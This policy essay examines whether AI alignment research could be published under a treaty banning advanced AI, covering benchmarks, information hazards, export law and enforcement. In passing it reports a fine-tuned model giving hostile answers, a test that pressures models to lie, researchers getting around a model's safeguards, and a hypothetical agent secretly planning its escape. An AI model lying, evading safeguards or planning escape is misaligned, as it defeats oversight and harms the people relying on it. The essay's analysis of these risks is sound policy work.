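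In 2023, some alignment researchers thought H3 was unlikely to lead to the best models or bring powerful AI noticeably closer. The later use of Mamba suggests they somewhat underestimated this line of work. But interpretability deserves only a small part of the credit, because state-space models already existed and researchers had used associative recall as a test since at least 2014. Fu and colleagues might well have found the same weakness without Anthropic's paper, perhaps some months later.

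The case is still a warning for a licensed laboratory, because the induction head let designers test a new design on a toy task before spending money on a large model. Outsiders under a limit on computing power would need this kind of help. An interpretability result that explains why a large-scale technique works could let them look for a replacement using only a few chips.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, thinks interpretability has helped model designers more than this. He argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that long study of attention has led to numerous fundamental improvements. One of his examples is the attention sink, a model's tendency to attend heavily to the first few words of a text whatever they mean. Researchers found in 2023 that a model could keep working through very long texts if its memory retained those words. Potts was answering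 people who doubt that interpretability is useful, and he counts as interpretability some informal analysis that many specialists would call ordinary engineering. Under his broader definition, a rule that exempted interpretability from secrecy would release a good deal of capability research.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

A reviewer at a licensed laboratory would have trouble separating safety findings from capability findings by looking at which test scores they improve, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using the weighting that captured the most variation among the models, about 71 percent. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety test and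 their ranking on capability, where 100 percent would mean identical rankings.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people find helpful | 79% |
| GPQA, used in research on supervising advanced AI | It answers graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 20% |
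| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get around its safety training | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

About half of the safety tests mostly measured general capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues warn that a company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing." They also found that arguments about which problems belonged to safety poorly predicted the measured results. For instance, two common ways of scoring a model's calibration sound alike, but one had a correlation of 20 percent with accuracy and the other 95 percent.

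These figures compare different models, so they do not show what happens when a researcher applies a safety technique to one model. A bigger model may score higher on truthfulness because it knows more, but a training method could still improve truthfulness without adding knowledge. A low correlation does not prove that a finding is harmless. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability because it had no well-established tests. A reviewer could use their method to identify suspicious claims, but would still have to measure each new technique's effect on capability directly.

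MASK, a test that several of the same researchers published in 2025, separates the two better. It first measures what a model believes and then pressures it to lie. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. If a method raised a model's honesty score on this test, the improvement would be less likely to come only from greater capability.

Ren and colleagues recommend working on safety problems that will remain as models improve. That advice suits a licensed laboratory, because solutions to the problems that more capability would solve anyway are the most likely to help a forbidden project.

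### What different results give away

The risk of publishing depends heavily on the kind of result and on whether the laboratory can describe it without explaining how to reproduce it.

| Result | What an honest reader gets | What someone building a forbidden system gets | Can the laboratory release a summary without the method? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration of danger | A reason to look for the same fault and to support the prohibition | Evidence that a capable system exists, and a fault to avoid | Usually, but readers must trust the laboratory |
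| Safety test | A way to compare systems | A measure of progress, and something to train against | Yes, it can publish scores and keep the questions |
| Interpretability tool | A way to look for deception and hidden faults | Quicker diagnosis of failed training, and sometimes an idea for a better design | Partly, since it can report what the tool found in one model |
| Training method | A way to make permitted systems more reliable | A more useful system that is easier to control | Rarely, because a sentence may be enough for an expert |
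| Proof that a design works | Confidence that a system will behave as intended | A design to copy, and less fear of losing control of it | It can release the claim, but nobody outside could check it |

Demonstrations of danger are usually among the safer results to release. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time. Knowing this helps anyone who trains models, but it does little to make a model more capable. A demonstration by a licensed laboratory would be riskier to release if its system were far ahead of anything outside. For example, a report that an agent had spent a month secretly planning its escape would also reveal that someone had built an agent able to work for a month.

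A test becomes less useful once the laboratory publishes it in full, because the questions may end up in later models' training data. The laboratory would therefore have a reason to keep part of every test private, even if outsiders could learn nothing dangerous from it.

A proof that a general agent was safe would be the most valuable result to both kinds of reader, but nobody has one now. Some governments might obey a prohibition mainly because they feared losing control of what they built. If a licensed laboratory announced that it had solved this problem, they would learn that a solution existed, much as the news of Hiroshima showed other countries that an atomic bomb could be built. They would then have less reason to hold back, even before they knew the solution.

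Methods for automating alignment research would be especially hard to release safely. An AI system that can design, run and interpret alignment experiments can probably do much the same for other AI research. A reviewer could remove the alignment examples from a paper about such a system and still be left with a guide to building an automated AI researcher.

### Arguments about disclosure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguished data hazards, which come from details such as a weapon's blueprint, from idea hazards, in which a general idea can be dangerous without any details. He also described attention hazards, in which pointing to a subject tells people where to look. A licensed laboratory that removed the dangerous details from a paper would deal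 with the data hazard but could leave the other two.

In a 2017 paper on openness in AI, Bostrom favored letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and examine its goals. He worried more about openness on the science and code behind powerful systems, because it could keep competitors close together and tempt them to cut back on safety to win. His advice is easy to follow for a safety test but harder for feedback training, which is both safety work and part of the science behind powerful systems.

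Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked in 2020 whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would defend against them. Their answer depends on whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway, whether each can use it, and whether a good defense exists and can spread quickly. Publishing a software flaw often favors the defenders, because the software's maker can send every user a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same about AI, where many harms have no such fix. This is a strong argument against publishing anything that would help someone build a forbidden agent, because a defender could not undo the agent with an update.

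Alignment results differ from most dangerous knowledge, however, because the public may be better off if a rule-breaker has them. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose for illustration that outsiders have a 10 percent chance of building a forbidden system, and that such a system has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. The total risk of disaster is then 5 percent. If a published alignment method cuts the system's chance of causing a disaster to 20 percent, publishing it lowers the total risk as long as the outsiders' chance of building the system stays below 25 percent.

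The calculation also assumes that the outsiders would use the method. They are more likely to use one with a low alignment tax, as Ouyang and colleagues point out. But a safety method that does not reduce performance, or even improves it, is also one of the most useful to a forbidden project. And a method that keeps a system obedient to its builders does not prevent them from using the system to harm others.

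Some alignment groups have tried keeping their work private. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. It feared that a better basic understanding of AI might speed up the development of dangerous systems. It also wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without first asking whether they were safe to share. Two years later MIRI reported limited progress on the research it had been most excited about. Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy contributed, partly because they haven't seen the work.

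Conjecture, a London company, published a more detailed policy in July 2022. The policy divided information into secret, private and public, and restricted secret information to particular people. Both groups were small, and their staff knew about the concern when they joined. Neither group has shown that withholding information delayed anyone.

Supporters of open interpretability research reply that the field is young, and that secrecy would keep out the new people it needs. They add that developers have mostly improved AI by trial and error, with little help from interpretability. Some still favor sharing the riskiest findings only within a trusted circle. But interpretability may have helped so little because it does not yet explain much. If researchers come to understand models well enough to detect deception reliably, the same understanding could show how to build better models.

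Others suggest that alignment researchers study narrower questions. Research on how a model represents its goals may help designers less than an attempt to explain the whole model. The narrow approach could also miss dangers that nobody had thought to look for. A licensed laboratory could do the broader work in secret and publish the narrow findings, while outside researchers continued to study older, public models. The laboratory would still need to judge each finding separately. A few discoveries, such as the transformer, matter far more than the rest, so a long record of harmless publications would be weak evidence that the next one was safe.

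## What rules on AI research results have been proposed or adopted?

So far, AI companies have mostly decided for themselves which findings to publish. Governments have made rules about who may buy AI chips and, more recently, who may use certain models, but hardly any about what researchers may write. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty that would ban some research and its publication.

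### What companies hold back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It published a paper about the model but released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full version to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, while its staff and outside researchers looked for misuse, and the full model in November. This approach became known as staged release.

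In August, before OpenAI had released the full-size GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of it. They had little experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's caution had delayed public access to a model of that size by only about six months, partly because its paper explained how GPT-2 worked.

In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as an online service, an approach that Toby Shevlane later called structured access. This approach lets a developer refuse a customer or withdraw the service, whereas it can't take back a model that someone has downloaded. Structured access protects the model but not the methods that a company publishes.

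In 2026 the US government began restricting who could use new AI models. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both down for everyone. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic said the government was reacting to a report from Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. The government lifted the ban by the end of the month, but Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to American organizations that officials had approved. A June executive order also set up a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Both measures apply to finished models and don't cover papers about how to train them.

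Companies have become stricter about publishing papers for their own reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research before publication, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including some containing sensitive information about its Gemini models. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

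DeepMind's reviewers apparently asked whether a paper would help a competitor, and a licensing authority would ask a similar question. But delaying a paper by six months is useful mainly in a fast-moving market, and a licensed laboratory might have to withhold a method for decades.

A company can also publish what a system produces without releasing the system. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can confirm those results without using the model or trusting OpenAI. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

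A licensed laboratory could release mathematics in the same way. A proof doesn't reveal how anyone trained the model that found it. It would still show competitors what such a model can do, and they could train their own models on the proofs. The approach would work less well for alignment, because no program can check a laboratory's claim that a general agent is safe.

### Export rules and the exception for published work

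US export law covers some technical information as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export. But the rules generally do not apply to unclassified information that its owner has made public without restrictions, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. They also generally exclude fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Some encryption software is still covered even after it is published.

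This exemption protects ordinary science, but it makes export law a poor tool for containing algorithmic insights. A company that needs a license to share a controlled technique privately with a foreign customer can avoid the requirement by making the technique public.

Export law briefly covered model weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which the law firm Steptoe describes as the first export control on weights. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still send weights to most places, but the most advanced American weights needed strict security if a company stored them abroad.

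The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model's training had exceeded the threshold. There is little point in guarding weights when anyone can download better ones. But each time a developer released a stronger open-weight model, the government would lose control over some closed models too, so the least cautious developer would in effect decide how much the rule covered.

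On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The announcement did not specifically address the control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster noted in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. The law firm Pillsbury later warned that the rule was still legally in effect, so companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it.

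The Commerce Department repealed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule instead requires a supplier to get a license for advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to give companies from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million on the government's scale of chip performance. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI, rates about 15,800 on that scale, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

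### Why the MIRI draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea," but they think a limit on computing would soon fail without such restrictions. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allows smaller runs without approval.

From past trends, they assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After *t* years, a system that takes 10^24 operations today would take

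10^24 / 3^*t* operations.

After four years that is about 1.2 × 10^22, just above the level at which monitoring begins. It falls below that level about two months later, and developers could then train the system without telling anyone.

The draft also lets people keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. It estimates that those chips would need two years to carry out 10^24 operations, so cheating with them would be slow. But after four years of algorithmic progress at the assumed rate, the same chips could train an equivalent system in nine days, and after eight years, in less than three hours.

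The treaty's members could keep lowering the limits, but then inspectors would have to find smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues think groups of fewer than 100 may already be quite difficult to find. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

The threefold rate would probably be too high if the rest of the treaty were in force, because researchers need chips for experiments and would have fewer of them. Nobody knows how much limits on chips alone would slow research. If the computation needed halved only every three years, the hundredfold fall from one threshold to the other would take about 20 years. If it fell by a factor of 60 a year, Scher's figure for developers catching up, the same fall would take just over a year.

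Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A future discovery of that size could leave inspectors no time to adjust. Researchers might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs few chips, and limits on computing would then offer little protection.

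### Which research would be illegal?

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would make the treaty harder to verify or "materially advance toward" superintelligence, meaning AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It covers training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, remains legal if it does not advance general abilities.

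Scher and colleagues propose an international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, that would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available for the agency to review. They would have to stop prohibited research completely, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues include this many activities to stop people from dividing a project among several countries. For instance, a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

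The agency would also keep a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10^22 operations could use only those. American and Chinese inspectors would check the code on site before training began. This may be the draft's most useful protection against leaks, because even after a leak, someone who had learned a forbidden method could not openly use it in a monitored data center.

The definition of restricted research is hard to apply to alignment, which Article VIII does not mention. Fu and colleagues' H3 design would probably be restricted if it made general models much cheaper to train. Anthropic's account of induction heads helped the designers of H3, but it would probably be legal because it described a mechanism and offered no new training method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback could be legal or restricted, depending on whether officials decided that bringing out abilities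 a model already has would "significantly increase model capabilities."

Scher and colleagues expect the agency to answer researchers' questions and revise the categories as the field changes, much as a US agency does for nuclear secrets. In an emergency, the agency's head could change the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

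This would let the rules keep up with research, but scientists could not be sure that a legal project would stay legal. A student might start a thesis on a permitted method and discuss it with colleagues for a year before the agency prohibited it. The agency could easily stop the thesis, but it would struggle to contain the idea because the colleagues would already know it.

In the United States, a ban on publishing or teaching would also face a free speech challenge. Scher and colleagues cite the secrecy of Restricted Data as a precedent, but acknowledge that the *Progressive* case left open whether that secrecy is constitutional. They also cite the old export rules on encryption, which are less encouraging because the government loosened them while Bernstein's case was still in court.

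They suggest that governments begin with research funding and publication, because most scientists want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Funding is the easier place to start because the US government already chooses which research to pay for, and its 2026 policy on dangerous biology works mainly by withholding money. But private companies pay for much of the most advanced AI research, so a government would need a law to stop them.

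The draft also has to allow for models that are already public. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many of these had downloadable weights. The draft would let people keep using these models but ban further training of them above 10^23 operations. Smaller training runs would still be allowed, but those above 10^22 operations would need approval.

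The ban on teaching is similarly unclear. A professor could presumably still explain the transformer, since it is no longer new research, but Article VIII does not explicitly exempt methods already in print.

### Watching the researchers

Article IX would have each government set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, with someone from the researcher's own government present. They could also track where these people worked and place auditors in organizations that seemed especially risky, such as former AI laboratories.

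This would be practical only if few people needed watching. Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups.

| Group | Estimated number | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People critical to the most advanced AI | Hundreds | Common opinion in the industry |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, which add up to 2,708 names, plus an allowance for other companies |
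| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million | Published staff numbers |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI websites and courses |

If one official could conduct 200 interviews a year (an invented figure), it would take 25 officials to interview all the technical staff at the top companies once a year, 350 to interview everyone who attends the conferences, and 50,000 to interview 10 million people with basic knowledge. The plan therefore depends on dangerous discoveries coming mainly from the smaller groups.

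That seems a fair assumption for methods that need thousands of chips, but it is much weaker for a new approach that a few people could develop on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments might miss such a group, and would rely partly on whistleblowers. The draft would cancel any contract that prevented a worker from reporting a violation, and offer asylum to the worker's family. A person working alone has no colleague to report them, but would also have trouble testing whether an idea worked at large scale.

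Under the draft, each government would also set up a secure way for people to report restricted methods they discover by accident. Researchers would then have somewhere other than a journal to take a dangerous result, an option Szilard and the flu scientists lacked.

But the report would go to the Technical Body's research division, where every member country has a representative. Another article requires the Technical Body to pass all information relevant to compliance to the United States and China. So a student in Brazil who reported a much cheaper way to train AI might be giving the method to the two governments best able to use it. The draft also calls for officials to protect sensitive information, but it does not specify how they can do this while disclosing everything relevant to those governments. A safer rule would be to tell the two governments that someone had reported a discovery,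 but show the method only to a few reviewers.

Countries outside the treaty would not have to restrict research at all. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to persuade nearly every other country to join. They propose denying chips to countries that refuse, then imposing sanctions, and as a last resort using sabotage or military attack. These measures might stop a large data center, but they are poorly suited to stopping a scientist in a country outside the treaty from posting a paper, which people in every member country could read within minutes. The list of approved techniques would keep the paper's method out of monitored data centers but not hidden ones.

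### Who would decide what a licensed laboratory could release?

The MIRI draft does not provide for a licensed laboratory to develop advanced AI during the ban. Scher and colleagues mention a "globally-monitored AI development project" only as one possible condition for ending the ban. The Technical Body could authorize exceptions for activities it considered safe, including training runs above the limit, but the draft sets no separate rules for publishing the results of those activities.

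The draft has rules for the agency's own tests of models. The agency could give governments a summary of the results, but a government would need the owner's consent to use a model it had not trained. The agency's head could share more detailed information with governments or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. This would allow the agency to publish a warning. It could also allow the agency to publish an alignment method, though the draft does not say how to weigh the method's benefits against the help it would give to someone breaking the ban.

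In their plan for MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting research before the facility shares it, but they do not say who would vet it or what a country could do if the facility refused to show it a result. They also say that they do not address the specific rules needed to enforce a ban.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two colleagues, proposes national licenses for AI developers, an international regulator and an international research laboratory. It is much more specific about limits on computing than about who could read the laboratory's findings or overrule a decision to withhold them.

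If there is only one international laboratory, its members will expect to see the results they are paying for, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. With several national laboratories, each government could keep its own results at home, but two laboratories might make the same discovery and disagree about whether to release it. The more permissive one would then publish what the other wanted to keep secret. A shared reviewer could prevent this, but it would have to see every laboratory's secrets.

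Whoever decides what to withhold could also use secrecy to hide mistakes or gain power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring in their draft treaty, but argue that the danger is greater without one, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They propose narrow legal powers, shared control among countries and more openness about how officials use those powers.

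Shared control would help most when the governments disagreed, and much less if the United States and China both wanted to hide the same thing, such as a failed safety test in a joint laboratory. The draft treaty protects whistleblowers who go to its own institutions or to a member government, but not researchers who distrust all of them and go to a newspaper.
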